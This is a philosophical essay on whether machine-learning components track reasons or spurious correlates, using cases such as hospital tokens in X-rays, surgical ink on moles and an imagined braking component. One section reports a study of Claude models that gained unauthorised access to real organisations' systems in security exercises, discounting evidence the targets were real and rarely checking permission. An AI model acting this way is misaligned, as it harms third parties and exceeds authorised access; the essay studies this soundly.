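As an example of coincidence, Steinmann and colleagues imagine a set of bird photographs in which the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature and the pictures of landbirds don't. The signatures go with waterbirds only because of how the collection was put together. If one of the signed pictures had shown a landbird, the signature would still have been there and a program that relied on it would still have answered "waterbird", so the absence condition fails.

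A common cause can produce a large, stable correlation even though the absence condition fails. The standard example is a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Bell and Wang (2024) recount in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that heat maps showed the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token identifies the hospital, which is a good guide to the diagnosis because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

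Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861, because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai but only about one in five of the others did. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

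That drop could have had other causes, so the researchers also varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew new training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. With unequal rates, its score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported the same problem in networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which relied on features such as text markers and the patient's position and lost much of their accuracy at new hospitals.

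Suppose a network relies on the token alone and correctly reports pneumonia in a patient at Mount Sinai. If this patient's lungs had been clear, the token would have been in the same place and the network would still have reported pneumonia. Philosophers usually assess such a case by keeping the past as it was and changing only the fact in question, so the patient is still on the table in the same hospital. This rules out the objection that a person with clear lungs would never have gone to Mount Sinai.

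The exclusion isn't always so clear. Bell and Wang point out that tides are larger when nights are brighter, because both depend on the phase of the moon, and that a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight. The model would be wrong if a barrier made tonight's tide smaller, but right if the tide were smaller because the moon was in a different phase. Whether it tracks the tide depends on which of these changes we imagine, and for most purposes a change in the moon is the more natural one.

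A feature can also be an effect of the reason. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so ink in a photograph is a clue that a doctor was worried. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma classifier on images of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink. The classifier raised false alarms for 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. It caught 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, it still caught all 23, with only three false alarms. Two years later, the group reported that some of the scale bars in such pictures also increased false alarms.

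The real classifier clearly used more than ink, since it did well without any. A classifier that used *only* ink would satisfy the absence condition for the doctor's suspicion, because if the mole had looked harmless, the doctor would not have marked it and the classifier would not have flagged it. It may not satisfy that condition for melanoma, because a harmless mole that looked equally strange would have received the same ink. It more clearly fails the presence condition for melanoma, because a melanoma that no doctor has examined has no ink around it, and an automatic classifier is partly meant to find such cases.

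Suppose the town replaced its painted stripes with lights in the road that came on only while somebody was crossing. A component that braked for the lights would now pass the absence condition at every crossing, even though nothing inside it had changed. It would pass because the person crossing triggers the lights, whereas the paint was there whether or not anyone was crossing.

The tie can also be a law of nature. A clamp meter closes around a wire and measures the current in it through the magnetic field the current produces. Imagine a component that uses such a meter to keep an electrical cabinet locked while a current is flowing. The reason for keeping the door locked is the current, but the component receives only the field. For a steady current, the strength of the field, added up around a closed loop, is proportional to the current passing through the loop. As long as the meter works,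 neither the current nor the field can occur without the other. Both conditions therefore hold, premise 2 is false, and the argument from tracking does not apply here.

That seems the right result for a meter, but it shows a limit of Nozick's conditions. The lock varies equally with the current and the field, and only the current is a reason to keep people out. If responding to a reason were just tracking it, the component would respond to both in the same way, and there would be no further question about which one it responded to. Anyone who thinks there is a further question needs more than those conditions to answer it.

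### The red barn

Saul Kripke pointed out another odd property of tracking in lectures on Nozick. A man drives through a district where the locals have put up façades that look like real barns from the road, in every colour except red. He sees a real red barn. Had there been no barn there, there would have been a white façade instead, and he would still have believed he was looking at a barn. So he does not track "there is a barn". But he would not have believed that there was a *red* barn, so he does track "there is a red barn". By Nozick's conditions, he knows that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

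The same can happen to a car. Suppose a town posts a warden at a crossing. On days when no warden is free, it slows traffic with a life-size cardboard warden, which it puts further along the road and never on the crossing. A component in the car has two signals. "Person" comes on for any human outline, and "person at a crossing" comes on only for a human outline with stripes beneath it. Today the real warden is at the crossing and both signals are on. If there had been no person in the road, the cardboard warden would have been out, so "person" would still have been on but "person at a crossing" would have been off. The component therefore tracks "a person at a crossing" but not "a person", even though there can't be a person at a crossing without there being a person.

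Nozick had already accepted that someone can know one thing without knowing what follows from it. He thought this explained how we can know we have hands without knowing that no demon is deceiving us. Kripke's case makes this position look much less attractive, because it involves nothing as exotic as a demon. Defenders of Nozick can answer that the method has to stay fixed. If the man believes there is a barn *because* he sees a red one, that method would not have led him to mistake the white façade for a barn. The car's designers could do something similar by letting "person" come on only when "person at a crossing" does. The cardboard warden would no longer cause trouble, but the component would not come on for a child on a country lane.

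A component of that kind is better than the one that uses stripes alone. It brakes only when it finds both an outline and stripes, so it does not brake at empty crossings, and in an ordinary town it could track "a person at a crossing" almost perfectly. If the developers had required it to "brake for pedestrians at crossings", it would meet the requirement. But the crossing is not part of the reason to stop. A tracking result is only as good as the description of the fact being tracked, and someone has to get that description right before testing starts.

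### What actually caused the output

The discussion so far has depended on what would have happened in other situations. Sartorio argues in *Causation and Free Will* (2016) that control over an action depends only on the action's actual causes, which can include absences. On her view, what would have happened in other situations can only be evidence about those causes.

On an empty road without a crossing, a careful driver and the component that uses stripes both keep going, and their behavior is identical. The driver keeps going partly because nobody is in the road. That plays no part in causing the component's behavior, which results from the absence of stripes.

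The two approaches can disagree. Suppose an attentive safety driver would correct the car whenever there were stripes without a person or a person without stripes. The car as a whole then meets both of Nozick's conditions. Today a person is at a crossing, the component brakes because of the stripes, and the safety driver has nothing to correct. Nozick's conditions classify the component correctly only if we first exclude the safety driver as a different method. Sartorio's approach doesn't need this step, because the stripes caused the braking and the safety driver played no part in causing it.

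The ink case is harder for Sartorio. A melanoma makes a mole look strange, the doctor marks the mole because it looks strange, and the ink makes the classifier report a melanoma. Philosophers dispute whether a cause of a cause is always itself a cause. If it is in this case, the melanoma caused the report, so the right fact is among the report's causes even though the classifier detects nothing about the skin. Sartorio could reply that this isn't enough, and that in other patients the absence of melanoma must also cause the classifier not to report one. That is a reasonable addition, but when no doctor has examined the patient, the absence of melanoma doesn't cause the classifier's negative result.

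There is also the practical problem that a recording of a braking event does not show what caused it. An engineer who wants to know whether the stripes were responsible will remove them and see what the component does, so the other situations still matter, if only as evidence. The two views therefore differ less in engineering than in philosophy. They differ most over components with backups and supervisors, where the output would have been right anyway.

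### What makes a correlation "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers seldom mention Nozick. They say that a model relies on a "spurious correlation", and they disagree about what that means.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arose by chance or from a common cause, rather than from one thing causing the other. The photographer's signature and the hospital token are spurious in this sense. So is the moonlight, although Bell and Wang note that it is a stable and useful guide to the tides. The ink is *not* spurious, since suspicious moles cause doctors to draw on skin, but it still produced 41 extra false alarms in Winkler's test.

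Bell and Wang read 65 papers to find out what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. They found four objections: the feature is irrelevant to the task, it doesn't carry over to new data, a person wouldn't use it, or using it does social or ethical harm. The metal token is probably open to all four. For features that aren't, what counts as a repair depends on which objection is being made. Adding images from more hospitals may be enough if the objection is that the token fails at new hospitals, but it may not be if the objection is that a doctor wouldn't use the token.

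More formal definitions don't settle the question. Ye and colleagues call a correlation spurious only when the input feature is not predictive. Steinmann and colleagues reject that definition and allow that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which examines tools for finding concepts inside networks, counts a feature as spurious if it is "predictive of the concept but not causally necessary for it". The ink is spurious under this definition, since a melanoma can occur without it. Read strictly, the definition also makes the field around the wire spurious, because the field is an effect of the current and not a necessary cause of it.

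*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) instead uses variation between environments. It divides the input into a part whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment and a spurious part that varies between them. This resembles tracking and gives researchers something to measure, but it can detect only the differences that the chosen environments contain. If every town in the data paints its crossings in similar places and has equally busy streets, the stripes will seem to predict the answer as reliably as the people do.

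Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, raised the difficulty when he retold the tank story in 1992. In the passage, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces, he asks whether a network that makes an unexpected association has failed to generalize. One could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the category. Both descriptions fit the photographs, but the army could choose between them because it wanted to find tanks.

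The example of the crossing that lights up shows how far the answers can diverge. In a town where the lights never fail and nobody crosses anywhere else, a component that brakes for the lights harms no one and works on every new recording. Human drivers would use the lights too. Irrelevance is the only one of Bell and Wang's four complaints left, and people who agree about every fact of the case could still disagree about whether that complaint applies.

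## Detecting a fact through its signs, and when a sign is only a correlate

Nothing detects a person in the road directly. Light bounces off the person's coat and reaches a driver's eye, and the driver's brain infers from outline and movement that a person is there. A camera supplies only a grid of brightness values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of seeing a chair across the room. You would not try to sit on it unless you took it to be a solid object some distance away, but only light from the chair has reached you.

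Relying on a correlated feature does not by itself rule out responding to a fact, so the braking component does not fail simply because it uses a feature that is not the person. Drivers respond to pedestrians by seeing their outlines, and an outline is also only correlated with a person's presence. A cardboard warden has one, and a child behind a parked van may not show one.

We need a principle to justify counting outlines as signs of people and crossings as mere correlates. It could be that the fact produces the sign, that the component combines several independent signs, that it changes its output when other evidence shows a sign to be misleading, or that its function is to detect the fact. A good principle should also apply sensibly to people who use rules of thumb, such as a driver who brakes whenever a ball rolls into the road because a child may run after it.

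### Signs that the fact produces

A person in the road produces the outline in the image but not the stripes. This principle therefore gives the expected verdict on the braking component, provided that it requires that particular person to have produced the sign. Pedestrians in general did help produce the stripes, since the town painted them where people cross.

The ball is a harder case because it arrives before the child does, so the child's being in the road can't have produced it. A game on the pavement produces both. Similarly, dark clouds are a sign of rain that hasn't fallen yet and so can't have produced them. If only effects can be signs, the driver who brakes for the ball is relying on a mere correlate, which seems wrong.

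Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain thought in terms of information, defined indication in a way that covers the ball example. For Dretske, one thing indicates another if, given the first and certain background conditions, the probability of the second is one. The second need not cause the first, since they may share a cause. The connection may also hold only locally. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. It would stop indicating this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them.

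But this definition would also admit the stripes in any town where the crossings are never empty. In the invented town centre, the stripes narrowly fail to meet it because 1% of the crossings in the recordings are empty. The outline also fails if the town uses cardboard wardens, as does the ball, since some balls roll into the road with no child following. Requiring certainty excludes nearly every sign that drivers use, but relaxing the requirement to "very likely" admits the stripes along with the others.

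### Several signs at once

People rarely depend on a single cue to detect another person. They notice an outline, a movement and perhaps a voice. A component that combined several such cues might seem to be detecting the person who produces them.

Suppose half of all frames show a person in the road, and each of three signs is present in 90% of the frames with a person and 10% of the others. If the signs are independent of each other given whether a person is there, finding all three makes the odds of a person 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1. Now suppose the three signs are stripes, a flashing beacon and a lowered kerb, which always appear together because they are parts of the same crossing. Finding all three then gives odds of only 9 to 1, the same as finding one. A component could therefore combine a dozen such signs and still detect only crossings.

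Independent signs are much better evidence, but they don't settle what a component detects. Dretske describes ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets inside the bacteria then seem to have given a false indication of where the oxygen-free sediment is, but one could equally say that they correctly indicated local magnetic north. Adding a light sensor would not settle this, because the bacteria's internal state could then count as indicating "magnetic north or dim light".

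In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature detects the more distant fact only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no complete list of nearer features could replace the fact. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, which completes the list. For a braking component, the list is complete even before the car is sold if its developers have stopped training it by then. Dretske later dropped the requirement for representation in general and kept it only for the kind of representation that can explain behaviour.

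The driver who brakes for balls knows they are a sign that children may be nearby, and so can easily add other signs, such as an ice-cream van or a school gate. Developers can retrain the component to use ice-cream vans, but then the developers, not the component, have seen the connection.

### Evidence that a sign is misleading

If the driver sees the ball fall from a delivery van, there is no longer much reason to expect a child, and a driver who understands the rule will treat this ball differently. The component that uses stripes makes no such adjustment. It brakes at an empty crossing even though the image that contains the stripes also shows that no one is there.

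A heat sensor that cancelled the braking whenever there was nothing warm ahead would fix this particular mistake, but it wouldn't help the child on the country lane, where the component never starts to brake. The component would also still be following a fixed rule, just a longer one, "stripes and warmth". The driver has no fixed list of exceptions and can respond to anything that bears on whether a child is coming, including things the driver has never encountered. No finite set of trials could prove that a component responds to evidence in this way, though a varied set could make it more or less plausible.

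This requirement is too strict for detectors in general. A smoke alarm detects smoke even though it cannot disregard burnt toast. But the requirement is close to the one Fischer and Ravizza set for people, whose recognition of reasons has to form an understandable pattern.

### Models that discounted signs of the real internet

Language models sometimes do no better than a heat sensor, even though they can take in almost any evidence that someone can put into words. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

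The instructions were a sign that nobody outside the exercise could be harmed. The fact that mattered was whether the systems belonged to real third parties, and the models received a good deal of evidence that they did.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the beliefs the model stated.

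Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. Researchers showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address the question in the rest. Part of this gap may arise because the copies were asked the question while the original model had to raise it unprompted, but that can't explain why the model so often gave the opposite answer.

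The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That figure later fell to about 15%, although the model had kept receiving evidence that the systems were real.

The researchers then edited the record to strengthen the evidence and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11% before the edit, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon the original plan every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of continuations.

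Contrary evidence might change what a component reports or what it does, and in Mythos 5 it changed only the report. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model's receptivity was better than its reactivity, although the effect of the flat statement suggests that it would meet their undemanding standard for reactivity. A reminder to stay within the task had a similarly fragile effect. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

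The other models failed differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy treated 66% that way. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this evidence had only a small effect when the researchers reran the model from that point. It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of the reruns, and in none of those where they replaced the name with an invented one.

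Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It almost never checked these signs of permission. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. So Opus 4.7 could revise its output in response to contrary evidence, but mostly when someone else supplied that evidence.

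These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers could not reproduce the original conditions exactly and used other language models to classify most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and least confident in its attempts to read the models' internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, one method of reading this activity found a signal that they were real, but the method can produce false descriptions.

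### What the component is for

The last of the four principles appeals to function. Because the developers built the braking component to detect people, that is what it is supposed to detect, and braking at an empty crossing is a mistake.

Functions help explain how mistakes are possible, because something can have a function without performing it. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Likewise, a component that braked at random would have the function of detecting people if its developers built it to do that. We can judge the component by what they intended, but we can't tell from their intention what training made it sensitive to.

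Philosophers of mind have a related problem, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it. Someone sees a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the "cat" state, so the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" and the person made no mistake. On the same theory, the component's "brake" signal would represent "occupied or empty crossing" and would never be wrong.

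Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, try to solve the problem by holding that a state represents whatever a selection process gave it the function of representing. The process is usually natural selection, but some versions include learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's version to AlexNet, an image classifier. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training tends to keep the connections that lead from that pattern to the answer "panda", so the network comes to use the pattern as an indicator of pandas.

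The difficulty returns if two features always went together during selection. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Philosophers usually pretend that, where frogs evolved, such things were always flies. Fodor argued that snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful, so selection could not have made the frog's visual state represent one rather than the other.

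The usual reply uses a distinction that Elliott Sober illustrated with a toy. Balls fall through layers with holes of different sizes, and the smallest balls, which all happen to be red, end up at the bottom. The toy has selected balls that are both red and small, but it has selected them *for* being small, since a small blue ball would also have got through and a large red one would not. Similarly, hearts pump and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for pumping.

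Defenders of teleological theories have argued that the frog's visual state represents flies, because the mechanism that detects dark specks would not have evolved if the specks had not been flies. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. Goode and Griffiths objected that, by the same reasoning, the state would represent only "something that improves my fitness", because if flies had not helped frogs to survive, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. They thought several descriptions could be right at once, depending on what a biologist wants to explain.

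Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, rejects their diagnosis but agrees that the argument fails. Sober's distinction separates properties that had a causal effect from those that didn't, such as the colour of the balls. But the flies' dark, moving appearance triggered the frog's tongue and their nutrients fed the frog, so both had a causal effect. Artiga adds that, on this argument, what a frog represents would depend on strange things, such as how hard it would have been to catch some other animal with the same proteins.

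Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what the frog's visual state represents. Millikan looks at the prey-catching system, which uses the state. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Neander looks at what the visual system could respond to. It has never been sensitive to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving.

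Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an invented species, shows how much these views differ. A mutation lets the kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, while on Neander's account it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run eagerly into the crowd.

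The braking component is in much the same position as the kimu. Matching the careful driver was useful because of the people in the road, so on Millikan's account the "brake" signal represents a person and is false at an empty crossing. If Neander's account extends to trained components, the signal represents stripes, because people never caused it. It is then true at the empty crossing, and the fault is in connecting it to the brakes.

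Neander also answers the objection that nobody sees anything except light. A visual system responds to light from a fly as a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round, so it represents the fly's features rather than the light. Similarly, a component that uses outlines responds to people by responding to their outlines. The component that uses stripes doesn't respond to people, so its response to stripes can't be a means of doing so. This distinction classifies the braking component correctly, and it explains why it seemed promising to require that the fact produce the sign. It doesn't cover the case of the ball, but Neander offers her account for simple perceptual states, and the driver also has a thought about a child who isn't there yet.

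### What the CoinRun agent represented

The CoinRun agent learned to play in levels where the coin was always at the far end. Butlin would treat it differently from AlexNet. A classifier learns the right answer to each separate input, while a reinforcement learning system learns to produce outputs because of the rewards they make possible later. Butlin argues that this makes such systems agents, whose goals come from their learning history. Philosophers known as radical enactivists would deny that controlling movement in this way requires representation, but *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning can have a representational interpretation.

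Artiga's objection applies to the agent as well as the frog, although Sober's distinction seems at first to work better for the agent. The reward came from the coin alone. The agent would have earned nothing by reaching an empty end of the level, and it would have earned the reward from a coin anywhere else, which suggests selection for getting the coin. But moving right also helped cause the reward, because it was how the agent got to the coin, whereas the redness of the balls played no causal role. Fodor would therefore say that nothing in the agent's history settles whether its goal was the coin or the far end.

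On Millikan's approach, the state that guided the agent to the end of the level would represent the coin, since reaching the end was useful only because the coin was there. When the agent runs past a coin that researchers have moved, that state misrepresents where the coin is. On Neander's approach, a state can represent the coin only if coins caused it. The agent got almost as much reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that something else caused the state. The state would then represent the wall or some other feature of the level, and the agent would not be making a perceptual mistake when it ran past the coin.

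A third version gives the same result as Millikan's, but for a different reason. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts Neander's theory with theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes the state. In training, the far end of the level varied perfectly with the coin's position, so a state that responded only to the far end could apparently still have the function of varying with the coin.

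Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, recounts a conversation with three philosophers who considered it accepted wisdom that nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem, though the post's author thought the theories had made important progress. We don't need to choose between the theories for the braking component, because Millikan's identifies what would count as a mistake and Neander's is a better guide to what the component will do on a new road. Even if the component has the function of detecting people, it responded to the person only if it has the sensitivity that Neander requires.

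### When a correlate is reliable enough

A defender of the component might accept all this but argue that braking for the stripes may still be a sound rule if they are a good enough guide in the places where the car drives.

Psychologists now view such rules more favourably than they did in early research on mental shortcuts, which concentrated on the errors they cause. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) draws on later work which found that, under uncertainty, simple rules that use the most relevant information can outperform complex methods that use far more, for example in predicting outbreaks of infectious disease. A complex method can fit chance patterns in past data so closely that it does worse on new data. In the town centre, too, the stripes could be a better guide than a detector that sometimes overlooks people.

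These shortcuts depend on regularities in the environment where people learned them, and they become flaws where those regularities no longer hold. A defender who relies on this research therefore has to show that the car's environment won't change.

There is also a philosophical argument for counting the stripes as a reason. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence*, hold that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that the person ought to do it. They argue that people regularly work out what they ought to do by thinking about their reasons, which would be a miracle if reasons were not evidence. They also argue that the theory explains why some reasons are stronger than others, since on their view a reason is stronger the more it raises the probability that one ought to act.

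By this measure, the stripes are a strong reason to brake. Half of the 10,000 frames show a person in the road, so without other information, the probability that the car ought to brake is 50%. Of the 5,000 frames with a crossing, 4,950 show a person, so seeing stripes raises that probability to 99%. If Kearns and Star are right, the component responds to a strong reason.

The most natural objection is that there can be evidence for something that isn't true. Kearns and Star consider a reliable newspaper that wrongly reports a famine in Africa. The report is evidence that its readers ought to send money to Oxfam, but it seems that only an actual famine could be a reason to send it. Similarly, suppose a thirsty man is about to drink from a glass that contains poison. Everything he can see suggests that he ought to drink, but some philosophers deny that he has any reason to.

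Kearns and Star reply that a reader who ignored the newspaper might be acting wrongly even though the report was false. They also argue that the objection would rule out too much, because most of the facts people cite as reasons only indicate what they ought to do. Even starvation is a reason to help only because starving people are badly off, and one can imagine a distant world where starving is pleasant. Evidence can also be wrong in a particular case. If a generally reliable phone book has the wrong number for John, the entry is still evidence of his number, because similar entries are correct. On this view, a crossing could provide a reason to brake even when it is empty.

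Their theory helps less with the child on the lane. Kearns and Star discuss a bomb hidden so well that nobody in the building knows about it. They say there is a reason to leave, and evidence that one ought to, although nobody *has* either. Likewise, the child's presence is a reason to brake whether or not the component registers it. So even on this theory there are two reasons, the stripes and the child's presence, and the component responds only to the stripes.

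The two reasons are also unequal, because the stripes matter only while it is unclear whether someone is in the road. Once a person is known to be there, the car ought to brake with or without a crossing, so it ought to brake in all 5,000 frames with a person, including the 50 without a crossing. The person's presence still matters when the stripes are known. Among the frames with a crossing, braking is right in the 4,950 that contain a person and pointless in the 50 that don't.

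Kearns and Star can accommodate this. On their theory, the strength of a piece of evidence depends on a relevant part of the other evidence someone has, and the stripes would add almost nothing to a clear view of the road. Their theory is therefore a poor defence of the component, because the image it receives on the country lane already contains the child's outline. The driver who brakes for a ball has no better evidence yet, because the child is still out of sight. Someone who drinks from the poisoned glass may be blameless because they also lack better evidence.

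## Whether a component must treat the fact as a reason

Suppose the developers replace the braking component with one that detects people well, on country lanes as well as at crossings. A person in the road now causes the car to brake, and the component relies on good signs that someone is there. To meet the strictest of the three standards, it would also have to act on the person's presence as something that counts in favour of braking.

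A consideration can cause what someone does without being the reason they act on. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would do this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the other man's fall, but he didn't let go for that reason, or for any reason.

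### Kant's shopkeeper

The usual example of the difference comes from Kant. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so even a child can safely buy from him, but he does it only because honest dealing is good for business. He acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and Kant denies that his action has moral worth. It is good that the child pays a fair price, but the shopkeeper doesn't deserve moral credit for it, since he would have cheated the child if cheating had paid.

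So far the shopkeeper resembles the component that uses crossing markings. Fair pricing goes with profit in his town, as stripes go with people. A tourist who will never come back would be a separating case, because the shopkeeper could profit by overcharging them. But suppose the town has no tourists and gossip travels so fast that overcharging never pays. The shopkeeper then charges fairly in every situation he could meet there, and he knows what a fair price is. His pricing varies with the fact and he detects it, but he still doesn't treat fairness as a reason.

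### Whether one must think of the reason as a reason

For Kant, moral worth requires acting from duty, which seems to require some thought of duty. Sliwa's *Moral worth and moral knowledge* (2016) defends a modern view of this kind, on which a person must care about doing what is right and know that the action is right. No braking component comes close to meeting these conditions.

Huckleberry Finn is the standard problem case for such views. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and that he may go to hell for it. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves praise anyway, because he responds to the features that make helping Jim right, even though he can't represent them as moral reasons. Julia Markovits similarly holds that an action has moral worth if the reasons that move the person match the reasons that make the action right, even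 if the person doesn't believe that it is right.

Errol Lord also denies that people must conceptualise their reasons in a particular way, but he requires them to know how to use a fact as the reason it is, and to act by exercising that know-how. A driver with this know-how might brake, steer away or sound the horn when someone is in the road, depending on what would help, and would drive on once the person reached the pavement.

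None of these three accounts requires people to think of a feature *as* a reason, but detecting the feature well is not enough. Arpaly says that people deserve more praise the stronger the moral concern behind their action, and Huck is concerned about Jim. If responding to the right feature were enough without any concern or competence, a smoke alarm would deserve credit for saving the people in a burning house.

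### The argument from the sociopathic soldier

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons are objectionable because they could not act for the right reasons. They meant the objection to apply even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but doesn't treat the harm he does to others as a reason against doing it. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, however well he behaved.

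Purves and his co-authors consider two accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, it is basically to have a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason for acting. Mark Schroeder emphasises salience, meaning that you find yourself thinking about the consideration when you think about the action. Purves and his co-authors hold that AI can have neither attitude. This was easier to say in 2015 than it is now, when language models regularly write out considerations before they act, although those considerations may not guide the action.

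They conclude that the objection gives a strong reason against using autonomous weapons for life-and-death decisions, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that the objection counts against a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not against an ordinary landmine, because only the first selects whom to kill. They think the discriminating landmine might still be the better weapon overall.

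A separate argument is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody could program a machine to have it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine need not follow a moral rulebook. The argument does seem to apply better to hand-written programs than to learned components, whose rules nobody writes, although a learned component may still have learned a bad rule.

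### Whether snow was the classifier's reason

Similar disagreements arise over much simpler machines. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that labeled an image "wolf" because of snow in the picture. The disagreement is over whether the snow was the classifier's reason or only the cause of the label.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks the snow was a reason, though a bad one. On his account, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf and found snow in the picture, so it concluded that the animal was a wolf. He is using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this makes its behaviour easier to predict. He doesn't claim that classifiers literally have beliefs. When a council bans tall buildings, we are satisfied to hear that it wanted to protect a park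 and believed the ban was necessary, and we don't ask how the councillors' brains produced the decision. Zerilli argues that machines that take over people's decisions should generally be held to the same standard, especially since neural networks and brains are both too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

He concedes that desires fit classifiers less well than beliefs do. A chess program can want to win in the sense that it works towards winning from many positions. A classifier seems to have no goal except to give the kind of answer it gives.

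Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view by defining a motivating reason more loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. A motivating reason can be mistaken, as when someone eats spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron. Similarly, snow can be a classifier's reason for answering "wolf" without being a good reason. If a system responds robustly to facts that really do favour its recommendations, Baum and colleagues are willing to call it "reasons-receptive", a term from Fischer and Ravizza.

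The two proposals treat the component that uses stripes differently. Zerilli judges explanations largely by how well they predict, which is a weak test when two features nearly always occur together. In the invented town centre, "it detects a crossing" predicts the component's behaviour correctly every time, so Zerilli has grounds to prefer it, but "it believes that someone is in the road" predicts almost as well. He also allows that an explanation can be valuable even when it names the wrong feature. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. Zerilli says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Baum and colleagues ask for the information that actually contributed to the output, which for the braking component would be the stripes.

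*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the comparison with people. People who give a reason for a decision often regulate their later conduct to fit it. If a driver says she stopped for a pedestrian, others can hold her to that reason in future. An explanation that LIME produces for a classifier's decision does not regulate the classifier's later decisions in this way.

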